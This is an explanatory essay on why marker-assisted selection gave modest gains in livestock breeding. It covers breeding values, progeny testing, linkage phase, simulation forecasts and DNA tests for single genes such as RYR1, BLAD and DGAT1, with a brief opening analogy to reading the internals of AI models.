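# Why marker-assisted selection fell short in livestock, and what that suggests about reading AI models

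## What livestock breeders select for and why they wanted DNA markers

In marker-assisted selection, breeders choose parent animals partly by testing their DNA at a few positions in or near genes that affect a trait such as milk yield. Geneticists began working towards it in the 1970s and expected a great deal of it. About three decades later, Dekkers and van der Werf still described its use as limited in *Strategies, limitations and opportunities for marker-assisted selection in livestock*. Dairy breeders have since turned to genomic selection, which adds up the estimated effects of tens of thousands of DNA positions, even though nobody knows what most of them do. Researchers who want to read AI models face a comparable choice. They can look for a few internal features whose meaning they understand, or train a predictor on all the numbers a model computes at some stage.

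Both livestock methods rest on a body of genetics that is a good deal older than either.

### What a parent passes on

A bull gives no milk, so a dairy breeder who buys one is paying for what his daughters will inherit. Geneticists call this the bull's breeding value, which is the sum of the average effects of all his genes on a trait, measured from the population mean. Dekkers (2012) gives a more practical equivalent in *Application of Genomics Tools to Animal Breeding*. Under some assumptions, an animal's breeding value is twice the amount by which its offspring are expected to differ from the average. The difference is doubled because a calf gets only half its genes from each parent. If a bull's daughters by ordinary cows give 300 kg more milk a year than the average cow, his breeding value is +600 kg.

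A gene's effect can depend on the other copy of the same gene and on genes elsewhere in the genome, but a parent does not pass those combinations on intact. Because breeding value is defined as an average, it leaves out the effects of these combinations and keeps the part that offspring can inherit.

Some traits depend on a single gene, such as whether cattle of European origin grow horns. For such a trait, breeders only need to know which versions of the gene an animal carries, as *Design and Optimisation of Animal Breeding Programmes* (Dekkers, Gibson and colleagues, 2004) explains. But most traits that earn a farmer money are polygenic, including milk yield, growth rate, fatness and longevity. Hundreds or thousands of genes affect each of these traits, most with small effects.

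Feed, weather, illness and luck affect these traits too. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population, that comes from differences in breeding value. Hill (2010) remarks in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* that it is widely misunderstood. It describes differences between animals, not how much of one cow's milk "comes from" her genes. Heritability is about 0.8 for human height. *The effectiveness of genomic selection for milk production traits* puts it at 0.28 for first-lactation milk yield in Korean Holsteins, the black-and-white dairy breed. At that value, a cow that outyields her herdmates by 1,000 kg probably has a breeding value about 280 kg above theirs, and her calves will not inherit the rest of her lead.

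Breeders cannot observe an animal's breeding value, so they predict it and judge the prediction by its accuracy, the correlation between predicted and true breeding values. Reliability is the square of accuracy. With one milk record per cow and a heritability of 0.28, reliability is 0.28 and accuracy is 0.53. Records on relatives can raise the accuracy. For a bull with a hundred daughters, each with one lactation record, it reaches about 0.94, because the chance effects of each daughter's environment and the effects of the half of her genes that came from her mother largely average out. For decades breeders have combined such records using a statistical method called best linear unbiased prediction, which weights each relative's performance by how much information it provides about the animal being evaluated.

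### What breeders achieved from records alone

Selection without any DNA testing had already transformed farm animals. Martin Zuidhof's team at the University of Alberta raised three kinds of meat chicken with the same feed and housing. One came from a strain that breeders had stopped selecting in 1957, another from a strain left unselected since 1978, and the third was a commercial bird from 2005. At 56 days they weighed on average 905, 1,808 and 4,202 grams. Because the birds were raised under the same conditions, the differences are due to breeding. Johnsson (2023), in *Genomics in animal breeding from the perspectives of matrices and molecules*, adds that genomic selection did not contribute to them. The first chip for typing chicken DNA at thousands of positions dates from 2005, and Aviagen, the company behind the commercial bird, began using genomic selection in 2012.

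Cattle changed more slowly, since a cow has only about one calf a year. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* reports that the average annual milk yield of US Holsteins rose from 6,309 kg in 1964 to 11,324 kg in 2004. Selection, rather than better feeding, was probably the main cause. From 1964 the University of Minnesota kept one line of Holsteins without selection and another selected for milk, both under the same management. The unselected cows' yield stayed the same, while the selected line's rose with the national average. Fertility fell over the same period, and a cow in 2004 took about 30 days longer to conceive than a cow in 1964.

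Breeders could do all of this without knowing a single gene for growth or milk. In 1949 the American geneticist Jay Lush wrote, in a passage that Johnsson reprints, that the inability to identify genes one by one was "almost no handicap to the breeder of economic plants or animals". He reasoned that a breeder who knew every gene behind a trait would do much the same as one who knew only how heritable the trait was and how much of its variation came from genes acting in combination. Both would pick the animals with the best predicted breeding values and mate them.

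The theory that grew up around this attitude has a standard model that assumes infinitely many genes, each with an infinitely small effect. Hill concedes that this is unrealistic and describes a good part of his field as unashamedly working at the level of a "black box", but he points to records showing that milk yields of US Holsteins rose in line with the model. The attitude has lasted. Michael Goddard, one of the geneticists who later proposed genomic selection, told the historians James Lowe and Ann Bruce that a colleague had complained he was "a geneticist who didn't study genes". TRANSGENE's *New publication* gives this remark as the source of their paper's title.

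Lush's argument depends on the breeder having records. There are none for a newborn calf, and waiting for them cost dairy breeders a lot of money.

### The rate of gain and the progeny test

How fast a population improves depends on four quantities, which the teaching text *The Breeder's Equation and Selection Response* puts into one line:

genetic gain per year = (selection intensity × accuracy × genetic standard deviation) ÷ generation interval

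Selection intensity is how many standard deviations the chosen parents are above the average candidate. It is 2.06 if breeders keep the best 5 per cent and 0.27 if they keep the best 85 per cent. The genetic standard deviation is the spread of true breeding values in the population, and breeders can do little to change it. The generation interval is the average age of parents when their offspring are born.

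Under this formula, chickens can improve quickly because a hen can have 120 chicks a year, which lets breeders be very selective, and the generations are short. In dairy cattle, raising the accuracy in the numerator also lengthens the generation interval in the denominator, because breeders must wait for a bull's daughters to give milk before they can predict his breeding value well.

Breeders do this with a progeny test. Weller, in *Marker-assisted selection in dairy cattle*, describes the Israeli version, which serves a population of about 120,000 cows. Each year breeders mate some 300 elite cows to a few of the best local and foreign bulls to produce about 50 bull calves for testing. When the calves reach sexual maturity at a year old, technicians collect about 1,000 semen samples from each and inseminate some 30,000 young cows. This produces about 5,000 daughters, or about a hundred per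 bull. The bulls are roughly two years old when these daughters are born and nearly four when the daughters calve and begin to give milk. After the daughters' first lactation, when the bulls are about five years old, the breeders keep four or five of the 50 bulls and cull the rest.

Canada ran the same kind of test on a larger scale. In *Strategy for Applying Genome-Wide Selection in Dairy Cattle*, Schaeffer (2006) reports that 64 months passed between the mating that produced a bull and the decision about him, and gives an estimated cost of 50,000 Canadian dollars to test one bull. With 500 bulls tested a year and 20 returned to service, testing cost 1.25 million dollars for each bull that passed.

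Schaeffer also works out what the effort bought. Breeders make four separate choices, because the fathers of future bulls, the fathers of ordinary cows and the two corresponding groups of mothers undergo selection of very different severity. His assumed values for a trait with a heritability of around 0.4 are these:

| Parents | Share kept | Selection intensity | Accuracy | Intensity × accuracy | Generation interval (years) |
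|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sires of bulls | 5% | 2.06 | 0.99 | 2.04 | 10 |
| Sires of cows | 20% | 1.40 | 0.75 | 1.05 | 6 |
| Dams of bulls | 2% | 2.42 | 0.60 | 1.45 | 5 |
| Dams of cows | 85% | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 3 |
| Total | | | | 4.68 | 24 |

Dividing 4.68 by 24 gives 0.195 genetic standard deviations a year. The accuracy of 0.75 for the sires of cows looks low for bulls with a hundred daughters each, but increasing it to 0.94 raises the result only to 0.21. Schaeffer expected real programmes to fall short of his figure because breeders select on many traits at once and hesitate to use young animals. That fits the range of 0.1 to 0.2 that Weller reports from earlier studies.

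The table also shows where the time goes. The sires of bulls have a nearly perfect accuracy, and they are ten years old.

### What a test at birth could add

Suppose breeders could test a newborn bull calf and use the best calves as sires of bulls as soon as they matured. The interval on that path might fall from ten years to two. If the test had an accuracy of only 0.60, compared with 0.99 from a hundred daughters, the path would contribute 2.06 × 0.60 = 1.24 to the total instead of 2.04. The new total would be 3.88 and the intervals would add up to 16 years, so the gain would be 0.24 standard deviations a year, about a quarter more than before. Progress would be faster despite the less accurate test because breeders could use the bulls eight years sooner.

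Breeders already had one prediction of a calf's breeding value at birth, the average of its parents' predicted breeding values, but it is the same for full brothers. Each calf receives a random half of each parent's genes, so two brothers can differ widely in breeding value, and breeders can't tell from a pedigree which one inherited the better genes. Dekkers and van der Werf explain that full siblings share half their gene copies on average, but at any particular place in the genome they may share both copies or neither.

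In 1983 Nicholas and Smith proposed doing without the progeny test. Breeders would keep an elite herd of several hundred animals and choose young bulls on the records of their mothers and sisters. This would shorten generations but make evaluations less reliable, and inbreeding would rise faster unless breeders took steps against it. Weller notes that no country replaced its progeny test with such a scheme.

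Some traits are harder to select for than milk. Dekkers lists several for which useful records come late or are expensive to collect. Longevity is known only at the end of an animal's life. Breeders can measure meat quality only after slaughter, so they must judge potential parents by their relatives. To measure disease resistance, they may have to expose animals to infection, after which they may be unable to sell or export breeding stock. In terms of the formula, breeders selecting for such traits must either accept low accuracy at the age of selection or lengthen the generation interval. Low heritability adds to the problem because each record then carries little information about breeding value. In simulations that Dekkers and van der Werf cite, DNA information promised the most benefit for these traits.

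Breeders looked for early signs of merit long before they could read DNA. They used blood groups to select chickens for disease resistance, and they tried using blood levels of a growth hormone, IGF-1, in young cattle and pigs to predict efficient growth. Dekkers considers the blood groups an early success but judges that such indicators had limited use overall.

Faster genetic gain would have been valuable enough to justify quite an expensive test. An improvement made this year persists in every later generation, but breeders pay for it only once. Weller estimated the benefit for the US dairy herd, assuming about ten million cows, a gain of some 100 kg of milk per cow each year, and a value of ten cents per kilogram. A technology that sped up this gain by a tenth would add milk worth 10 million dollars for each year of breeding. Over 20 years, with future income discounted at 8 per cent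 a year, the benefit would total 326 million dollars, enough to cover costs of about 32 million dollars every year.

DNA looked like the ideal early measurement, since an animal has the same DNA at birth as at ten years old, and males carry the genes for milk yield too. From the 1970s, laboratories could type markers. A marker is a position in the genome that differs between animals and can be tested cheaply, whether or not it affects anything. Breeders hoped to use markers to find quantitative trait loci (QTL), which are stretches of DNA that contain a variant affecting a measured trait.

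A marker can stand in for such a variant only if a particular version of the marker tends to occur with it, which geneticists call linkage disequilibrium. Suppose half the chromosomes in a herd carry version M of a marker and half carry m, and half carry Q, the favourable version of a nearby gene. If Q is on half of the M chromosomes and half of the m chromosomes, the marker doesn't help predict which calves carry Q. If Q is on 80 per cent of the M chromosomes and 20 per cent of the m chromosomes, calves with M will on average have better breeding values, and breeders can use the marker as a rough test for the gene even though nobody has identified it.

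The association between marker and gene weakens over generations. When an animal makes eggs or sperm, its paired chromosomes exchange segments, and an exchange between the marker and the gene separates versions that had been inherited together. If this happens in one transmission out of a hundred, 78 per cent of the original disequilibrium remains after 25 generations, compared with only 7 per cent if it happens in one out of ten. So a marker must lie close to the gene to stay useful across a whole population.

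How close the marker must be depends on the population's history. A few bulls father so many calves that the ten million US Holsteins have an effective population size of about 100, by an estimate Weller quotes. This means that chance and inbreeding affect them as they would an idealised population of 100 animals. Such narrow ancestry keeps long pieces of chromosome together. In Dutch Holsteins, geneticists found substantial disequilibrium over distances at which an exchange occurs in about 5 per cent of transmissions. In people, it generally extends less than a fifth as far. Dekkers and van der Werf point out that this long-range disequilibrium let breeders detect a QTL from markers some distance away, but also made it very difficult to tell which variant in the region was responsible.

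## How a mapped marker entered a selection decision

Dairy breeders first had to find a marker that tracked a QTL, and they searched for one in the large families of popular bulls. Suppose a bull carries versions M and m of a marker. Half his offspring receive M from him and half receive m. If he carries two different versions of a nearby QTL, the two groups will differ in average milk yield, because most of the M offspring received one version of the QTL and most of the m offspring received the other. If there is no QTL nearby, or if his two copies of it are the same, the averages will differ only by chance.

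Geneticists could compare the bull's daughters, using each daughter's own milk records, or his sons, using the records of the sons' daughters. Weller notes that comparing sons can give four times the statistical power for each animal typed, because each son's figure is an average over many cows. But comparing sons requires hundreds of progeny-tested bulls from a few sires, and only the largest populations had enough. Either way, a search across the whole genome needed few markers. According to Dekkers and van der Werf, one every 15 to 20 centimorgans was enough. A centimorgan is the distance over which paired chromosomes exchange segments in about one transmission in a hundred. The cattle genome is roughly 3,000 centimorgans long, so 150 to 200 markers covered it.

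### From a difference between offspring to a breeding value

Kinghorn's *Implementing direct and indirect markers* describes how a breeder would use a mapped QTL. The breeder types a sire and about 50 of his offspring for markers on either side of the QTL, and measures the trait in the offspring. The results indicate whether the sire carries two different versions of the QTL and, if so, which marker version accompanies the better one. The breeder can then type the sire's other offspring, including calves born years later, and choose among them without measuring the trait. For a carcass trait, the breeder can slaughter the first 50 to measure it and select among the rest.

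With fifty offspring split into two groups of 25, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of about 0.28 standard deviations of the trait, so only a QTL with a very large effect would stand out clearly. The work was also expensive. Kinghorn assumes it costs about $15,000 to evaluate one sire for ten regions of the genome, with five markers in each, and $120 to $150 to test each further calf. He therefore recommends starting with bulls of high merit whose semen is already widely used.

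Suppose a bull's M daughters give 160 kg more milk a year than his m daughters, and an exchange between the marker and the QTL happens in 10 per cent of transmissions. Then 90 per cent of the M daughters and 10 per cent of the m daughters inherited the better version of the QTL from him. The 160 kg difference is therefore only 80 per cent of the QTL's effect, which is 200 kg. Geneticists could not have calculated that effect from a single marker, because a QTL with an effect of 160 kg right beside the marker would produce the same difference. With markers on both sides, they could estimate the QTL's position and effect separately.

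If two full brothers by this bull have parents whose predicted breeding values average +400 kg, each brother's prediction without markers is also +400 kg. If one inherited M from his father and the other m, the predictions become +480 kg and +320 kg. The marker thus distinguishes calves with identical pedigrees, as breeders had wanted a test at birth to do. Even in a suitable family, the test fails when a calf is Mm like his father and nobody has typed his mother, because the breeder cannot tell which version came from which parent.

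### Three kinds of marker

How much of this work breeders have to repeat depends on how the marker relates to the gene. Dekkers (2004), in *Commercial application of marker- and gene-assisted selection in livestock*, distinguishes three kinds:

- A direct marker is the variant that causes the difference in the trait. Once geneticists have established its effect, breeders can test animals for it without pedigrees or performance records from the herd.
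- An LD marker is in linkage disequilibrium with the causal variant throughout the population. Breeders can apply one estimate of its effect to every family, although the marker will misclassify some animals.
- An LE marker has no association with the gene across the population as a whole, a state called linkage equilibrium. It helps breeders only within families, where they can follow a particular parent's chromosomes into the offspring.

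Dekkers observes that the markers that are easiest to use are the hardest to find. A family study with 150 to 200 markers yields LE markers. To find LD markers by searching the whole genome, geneticists needed one marker every 0.5 to 2 centimorgans, or 1,500 to 6,000 in cattle, unless they guessed the right gene from its known function. To find direct markers, they had to prove which variant in a region was the cause. According to Weller, they had done that for only two dairy QTL by 2007. For most mapped QTL, then, breeders had LE markers at best.

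Dekkers and van der Werf use four sires to show what is awkward about LE markers. All four carry M and m, so they look the same in a marker test. They differ in how the marker versions line up with Q and q, the better and worse versions of the QTL. Geneticists call this arrangement the linkage phase. In the first sire, one chromosome carries M and Q and its partner carries m and q, which they write as MQ/mq. For a QTL worth 200 kg and an exchange in 10 per cent of transmissions, the sires' offspring would turn out like this:

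| Sire | M offspring that receive Q | m offspring that receive Q | Average lead of M offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQ/mq | 90% | 10% | +160 kg |
| Mq/mQ | 10% | 90% | −160 kg |
| MQ/mQ | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Mq/mq | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| All four families pooled | 50% | 50% | 0 |

A breeder who learned from the MQ/mq family to prefer M would choose the wrong calves in the Mq/mQ family. In the MQ/mQ and Mq/mq families, selecting for M would have no effect at the QTL, and the breeder might pass over calves with better genes elsewhere. Pooling the records doesn't help, because the differences cancel out and the QTL cannot be detected. Ruane and Colleau make the same point about markers in equilibrium with a QTL in *Marker assisted selection for genetic improvement of animal populations*. Breeders therefore had to establish the phase separately in each family.

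They also had to do it again in the next generation. If a son receives MQ from his father and mQ from his mother, he has two copies of the better version, and the marker will not distinguish between his offspring. If he receives mq from his mother instead, he resembles his father. But any son who inherits M from his father has a one in ten chance that an exchange has put q beside it. Only new records on the son's own offspring or other close relatives could show which combination he carried.

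### Fernando and Grossman's model

Working out phases family by family was laborious, and it wasted the information in more distant relatives. Fernando and Grossman, in *Marker assisted selection using best linear unbiased prediction* (1989), found a way to analyse all families together. They extended the method that breeders already used to combine relatives' records by splitting each animal's breeding value into two parts:

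total breeding value = QTL effects + residual polygenic value

An animal's QTL effects are the effects of its two copies of the marked QTL, one from its father and one from its mother. The residual polygenic value is the sum of the effects of all its other genes, and the method predicts this sum from pedigree and performance as before.

The model gives each of a sire's two QTL copies its own effect, so nobody has to decide which animals carry Q. It uses the marker to estimate which copy an offspring received. If an exchange occurs between the marker and the QTL in 10 per cent of transmissions, the expected QTL effect in a calf that inherited M is 0.9 times the effect of the copy beside the sire's M plus 0.1 times the effect of the copy beside his m. If nobody has typed the calf, each copy gets a weight of 0.5. The method can therefore include animals without marker data, which in practice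 were the majority.

The same reasoning determines how much one animal's record counts towards another's prediction. Two half-sisters have an 82 per cent chance of inheriting the same copy of the QTL from their father if they received the same marker version from him, and an 18 per cent chance if they received different versions. Based on pedigree alone, the chance would be 50 per cent. Solving the equations for the whole population gives opposite estimates for sires with opposite phases, and two similar estimates for a sire with two equally good copies. The method also pulls estimates towards zero when few records support them, so a lucky result in a small family has little effect.

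Breeders had to supply two quantities in advance: the recombination rate between the marker and the QTL, and the amount of variation the QTL causes. Fernando and Grossman suggested estimating both from the data. Later simulations, which Weller cites, found that this was impossible with a single marker, because a large QTL far from the marker looks like a small one close to it. Computing was also a constraint, because each QTL adds two equations per animal. A model with ten QTL needs 21 equations per animal, compared with one for an ordinary evaluation. Fernando and Grossman warned that this might not be feasible for many animals and many QTL.

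### Choosing on the QTL, in tandem or on the sum

A breeder can use the QTL effects and the residual polygenic value in several ways. Suppose calf A has QTL effects of +100 kg and a residual polygenic value of +200 kg, while calf B has −100 kg and +500 kg. Selection on the QTL alone favours A, but selection on the sum favours B, which totals 400 kg to A's 300 kg. In tandem selection, the breeder first discards calves with poor QTL results, including B, and then picks those with the best residual values from the rest.

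Dekkers and van der Werf expect selection on the QTL alone to give the smallest response, unless the mapped QTL include all the genes that matter. It can still be worthwhile for disease resistance or meat quality, because breeders do not need to keep recording the trait once they know the marker effects. Tandem selection makes better use of the records but can still reject an excellent animal because of one gene. Van der Werf's *Examples of MAS in industry programs* describes a dairy study by Spelman and Garrick in which young bulls entered progeny testing only if they had at least one good copy of a QTL. This rule was competitive with selection on the sum only when the QTL effect was as large as one to two standard deviations of the trait.

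The theoretical case for using both sources of information came from Lande and Thompson (1990), in *Efficiency of Marker-Assisted Selection in the Improvement of Quantitative Traits*. They derived the best weights for an index that combines an animal's own performance with a molecular score, the sum of its estimated marker effects. Dekkers and Settar (2004), in *Long-term Selection with Known Quantitative Trait Loci*, show that this index is equivalent to adding the QTL value to the predicted value of the other genes. They also give Lande and Thompson's formula for the expected response, relative to selection on performance alone:

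relative response = √[p/h² + (1 − p)²/(1 − p·h²)]

Here h² is the heritability and p is the share of genetic variation that the markers explain. If the markers explain a quarter of that variation and heritability is 0.28, as for the Korean Holsteins' milk yield, the response is 22 per cent greater. It is 75 per cent greater at a heritability of 0.1, and less than 1 per cent greater at 0.8. The same formula suggests why markers would add little to a completed progeny test. A bull with a hundred daughters has a reliability of about 0.88. If that figure replaces heritability in the formula, markers that explain a quarter of the variation improve the response by only 0.3 per cent.

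These figures assume that gene effects add up and that breeders know the heritability and the marker effects without error. Lande and Thompson examined sampling error separately and concluded that breeders would first have to type a few hundred markers on several hundred to several thousand animals or plants. The substantial gains they found were for populations that come from crossing selected lines. When two inbred lines differ at both the marker and the QTL, every first-generation offspring of the cross is MQ/mq, like the first sire in the table, so breeders have only one phase to learn. Gimelfarb and Lande (1994), in *Simulation of marker assisted selection in hybrid populations*, tested the index in such a cross. Plant breeders can make these crosses easily, but dairy breeders had no inbred lines.

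### Why the sum can lose in the long run

Selection on the sum gives the greatest expected response in the next generation, but Gibson showed in 1994 that it can leave a population worse off later than if breeders had ignored the QTL. Dekkers and Settar work through an example in which breeders keep the best 20 per cent of each generation. The trait has a QTL with a very large effect, whose better version starts at a frequency of 10 per cent, and the heritability due to the other genes is 0.25. Selection on the sum is ahead at first, but selection on performance alone has overtaken it by the fifth generation.

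Performance records already reflect the QTL, so breeders who select on them also make the better version more common, but more slowly. In this example, selection on the sum gives the QTL four times as much weight relative to the other genes. Animals with two copies of the better version then become parents even when the rest of their genes are mediocre. Eventually nearly every animal has the better version under either method, and the early lead at the QTL disappears. The population selected on the sum stays behind in the other genes, because both populations improve at the same rate from then on.

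That last step depends on an unlimited supply of other genes. When Dekkers and Settar simulated only ten other genes, the population under selection on the sum had mostly caught up by generation 15. It did not catch up fully because weaker selection in the early generations had let chance eliminate more of the favourable versions.

This danger was fairly remote for dairy breeders. With the six-year average generation interval in Schaeffer's calculation, five generations take 30 years. The example also concerns animals that have records before selection, whereas bulls never have milk records of their own. Dekkers and van Arendonk derived weights that give the QTL less emphasis when the aim is long-term gain. For breeders who select on several QTL over a shorter horizon, the plain sum is close to the best choice.

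### How much faster breeders expected to progress

Meuwissen and Goddard, in *The use of marker haplotypes in animal breeding schemes* (1996), simulated a closed elite herd through five generations of ordinary selection and five more with markers. They varied the heritability, the importance of the QTL and whether breeders selected animals before or after recording the trait. Van der Werf's summary gives these increases in genetic gain:

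| Heritability | Share of genetic variation due to the QTL | Generation with markers | Selection after recording | Selection before recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 33% | First | 9% | 38% |
| 0.27 | 33% | Fifth | 2.3% | 15% |
| 0.27 | 11% | First | 1.3% | 8% |
| 0.27 | 11% | Fifth | 1.3% | 6% |
| 0.11 | 33% | First | 21% | 45% |
| 0.11 | 33% | Fifth | 6% | 23% |

The benefit shrinks over the generations when the QTL has a large effect, because selection makes the better version common and leaves less variation. Meuwissen and Goddard emphasised the early generations because they assumed geneticists would keep finding new QTL to replace the old ones.

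Their highest forecast was that markers would increase the gain in a carcass trait by 64 per cent. This assumed that breeders selected parents first and slaughtered only the rejected half, then used the carcass records to guide marker-based selection in the next generation. If breeders instead slaughtered half the candidates for measurement before selecting, the increase would be 24 per cent. Few traits offered such favourable conditions. For a simple trait such as body weight, Kinghorn gives a typical estimate of 15 per cent.

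According to Weller, most dairy studies predicted that markers would speed up genetic gain by 5 to 20 per cent. The low figure came from Meuwissen and van Arendonk, who in 1992 used markers that explained a quarter of the genetic variation to improve the evaluation of progeny-tested bulls. This raised the rate of gain by only 5 per cent, because breeders already had most of the information they needed from the bulls' daughters. In elite herds without progeny testing, marker information raised the rate by 22 to 26 per cent.

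Breeders could also use markers to choose which young bulls to test. Kashi and colleagues estimated the benefit at 20 to 30 per cent in 1990, but van der Werf points out that this figure applied to only one of the paths by which genes reach the next generation. Spelman and Garrick found a benefit of no more than 2.5 per cent for commercial cows.

Larger gains required breeders to reorganise the whole programme. In a 1999 study that Weller describes, Spelman, Garrick and van Arendonk assumed that breeders knew every typed bull's QTL versions and their effects without error, although no breeder had a genetic test that accurate. Even if the QTL accounted for all genetic variation, adding them to a standard progeny test increased the rate of gain by less than 25 per cent. If breeders also used young bulls widely without waiting for their daughters' results, the rate could reach 2.2 times that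 of the standard test. Using young bulls this way without any QTL information increased the rate by 9 per cent, so most of the potential came from combining early selection with an accurate genetic test.

One of the surest uses of markers was checking parentage, which involved no QTL. Weller and colleagues genotyped 6,040 Israeli cows and found that the recorded father was wrong for 11.7 per cent of them, mostly because of mistakes at insemination. Simulations suggested that checking the parentage of bulls' mothers and test daughters would increase genetic gain by 4.3 per cent in a programme where a tenth of the recorded fathers were wrong. That is nearly as much as Meuwissen and van Arendonk expected from adding QTL information to a progeny test.

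Most forecasts also considered one trait at a time, while breeders select on many. Markers for meat quality help breeders improve it, but an animal chosen for those markers may be no better than average for growth. Dekkers and van der Werf expected marker-assisted selection mainly to shift progress towards the traits with markers and to add much less to total progress. They estimated an extra gain of up to perhaps 10 per cent for a conventional breeding programme, unless traits that are hard to measure accounted for most of the differences in profit between animals.

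## DNA tests for single genes of large effect

The forecasts of modest gains applied to traits that many genes affect. Breeders had more success with a few genes in which a single variant could kill an animal or spoil its meat. Johnsson names three variants that breeders successfully selected against with DNA tests. Two cause malignant hyperthermia and the RN meat defect in pigs, and the third causes an immune disorder called BLAD in cattle. Geneticists eventually identified all three causal variants, which gave breeders direct markers that they could use on any animal without first establishing the linkage phase in its family.

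### The pig stress gene

Pigs with malignant hyperthermia, also known as porcine stress syndrome, may die on the way to slaughter. The cause is a variant of RYR1, the gene for a channel that makes muscles contract by releasing calcium inside their cells. A change to one DNA letter replaces the amino acid arginine with cysteine at position 615 of the channel, and the altered channel releases calcium uncontrollably under stress. The pig then heats up rapidly, its heart races and it struggles to breathe, as *Pig Genome Editing for Agriculture* describes. Even if it survives until slaughter, its muscles turn acidic too quickly after death, which leaves the meat pale, soft and watery.

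Breeders had spread the variant because it also makes carcasses leaner. According to *Genetic Variability of Loci Affecting Meat Quality and Production*, it entered commercial breeds through Piétrain boars, which breeders used to reduce back fat.

MacLennan, Otsu and colleagues explain in *The role of the skeletal muscle ryanodine receptor gene in malignant hyperthermia* that stress triggers the condition only in pigs with two copies of the defective variant. Breeders could identify these pigs with halothane, an anaesthetic gas that also triggers the condition. But the gas did not reliably reveal carriers, the pigs with one copy, which can hold most of the copies in a herd. Suppose the variant is on 10 per cent of chromosomes and pigs mate at random. Then 1 per cent of pigs have two copies and 18 per cent have one, so carriers hold nine-tenths of all copies. Culling every pig with two copies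 would take ten generations to halve the variant's frequency to 5 per cent. With a DNA test that also identified carriers, breeders could eliminate the variant in one generation, provided they could do without 19 per cent of their breeding stock.

Fujii, Otsu and colleagues (1991) provided the basis for such a test in *Identification of a Mutation in Porcine Ryanodine Receptor Associated with Malignant Hyperthermia*. They found the same single-letter change in five major breeds of lean, heavily muscled pigs. The DNA around it suggested that all five breeds had inherited it from a common source, so one test could work for all of them.

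Figures on how far the variant declined are scattered. In an early survey in the United States, half of the pigs that arrived dead or dying at packing plants carried at least one copy. *A defect in dystrophin causes a novel porcine stress syndrome* reports that by 2006 the share among dead and non-ambulatory pigs was about 5 per cent. The frequency in healthy herds may have differed, but a tenfold drop is hard to explain unless the variant had become much rarer overall.

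Bavarian breeders eliminated the variant from their registered Landrace and Large White pigs. They had not yet eliminated it from the Piétrain, the breed they use to sire lean pigs for fattening. *Sexual Dimorphism of Metabolite Profiles in Pigs Depends on the Genetic Background* reports that fewer than 1 per cent of Piétrains had two copies, but by the calculation above, up to 18 per cent could still have been carriers. The variant is also common in at least one local breed. *Diversity across major and candidate genes in European local pig breeds* found it on 21 per cent of chromosomes in Krškopolje pigs, probably because farmers had crossed them with German Landrace.

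Removing the RYR1 variant did not end stress deaths. Many pigs without it are still sensitive to halothane and more likely to collapse after handling. American researchers traced one such syndrome to a defect in the gene for the muscle protein dystrophin, so a pig can pass the RYR1 test and still be at risk. Deaths, injuries and collapses affect less than 1 per cent of US market pigs but cost producers an estimated 50 million dollars or more a year.

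### The RN gene and BLAD

The RN variant is in the PRKAG3 gene. It changes one amino acid in an enzyme that regulates the energy balance of muscle cells, making the enzyme more active, so the muscles store extra glycogen, a reserve of sugar that turns into acid after slaughter. The meat ends up too acidic because its acidity keeps rising for too long, whereas in RYR1 pigs the acidity rises too fast.

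One copy of the RN variant is enough to cause the defect, so breeders could recognise carriers by measuring glycogen in their muscle or meat. *Joint analysis of quantitative trait loci and major-effect causative mutations* explains that these measurements also helped geneticists locate the gene. A DNA test can identify carriers at birth. It also distinguishes pigs with one copy from pigs with two, which pass the variant to all their offspring.

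In calves with two copies of the variant for bovine leukocyte adhesion deficiency (BLAD), white blood cells cannot attach to the walls of blood vessels and move into infected tissue, so the calves suffer repeated infections and usually die young. Carriers are healthy, and a calf can be affected only if both its parents carry the variant. A popular bull can therefore pass it to thousands of calves through artificial insemination before anyone notices.

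Artificial insemination also made the variant easy to control. A calf cannot have BLAD if its father is not a carrier, so breeding companies could prevent the disease by testing a few hundred bulls, without testing any cows. If all the bulls are clear, calves can inherit the variant only from their mothers, and its frequency halves in each generation. Johnsson notes that many breeding programmes now routinely test for harmful variants of this kind.

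### How geneticists found DGAT1

DGAT1 is probably the best understood gene for milk composition. *Evidence for and localization of proposed causative variants* credits Grisart and colleagues with a 2002 report identifying the variant responsible for its effect. The search began with the family comparisons that breeders used for any QTL. Thirteen bulls each appeared to carry two different versions of a QTL on chromosome 14, because offspring that inherited one of the bull's two copies of the chromosome gave milk with much more fat than offspring that inherited the other. Geneticists then narrowed the QTL's position to a 3-centimorgan stretch by looking for marker combinations that the high-fat chromosomes shared across families.

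The team assembled overlapping fragments of cattle DNA that covered this stretch and checked which genes lay in it. DGAT1 was an obvious candidate because it encodes the enzyme that carries out the last step in making triglycerides, which account for 98 per cent of the fat in milk, and because mice without a working copy produce no milk.

When the team sequenced the gene in bulls with both versions of the QTL and in some of their offspring, they found four differences. They could rule out one because some high-fat chromosomes shared it with the low-fat ones. Two others were in parts of the gene that do not code for protein. The fourth changes the amino acid at position 232 from lysine (K), which is positively charged, to alanine (A), which is not. Of the seven other mammals the team compared, six have lysine there and the seventh has another positively charged amino acid, so K is probably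 the original version in cattle as well.

The team then typed 1,818 Dutch bulls and 529 New Zealand cows for the variant, which geneticists call K232A. The table gives the estimated effect on a cow's milk if one of her A copies were K instead, along with the share of genetic variation among the Dutch bulls that the variant explained:

| Trait | Effect of one K copy, Dutch data | Effect of one K copy, New Zealand data | Share of genetic variation, Dutch bulls |
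|---|---|---|---|
| Milk yield | −316 kg | −161 kg | 27% |
| Fat yield | +10.5 kg | +7.5 kg | 21% |
| Protein yield | −5.6 kg | −2.6 kg | 10% |
| Fat percentage | +0.34 points | +0.42 points | 64% |
| Protein percentage | +0.08 points | +0.08 points | 18% |

The effects on yield were larger in the Dutch data, and the team could not say why. The percentages were calculated differently in the two countries, so the figures in the last two rows are only roughly comparable. But each effect had the same direction in both countries. In a later study of New Zealand crossbreds on pasture, *Effect of DGAT1 variant (K232A) on milk traits and milk fat composition* found that milk from cows with two K copies had 5.41 per cent fat, compared with 4.43 per cent for cows with two A copies.

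A single variant very rarely explains 64 per cent of the genetic variation in a trait that farmers measure on a scale. The team's work was also easier because one change in one gene caused the whole effect, and that change altered a protein. They warned that other QTL would be harder to identify because few would meet all these conditions.

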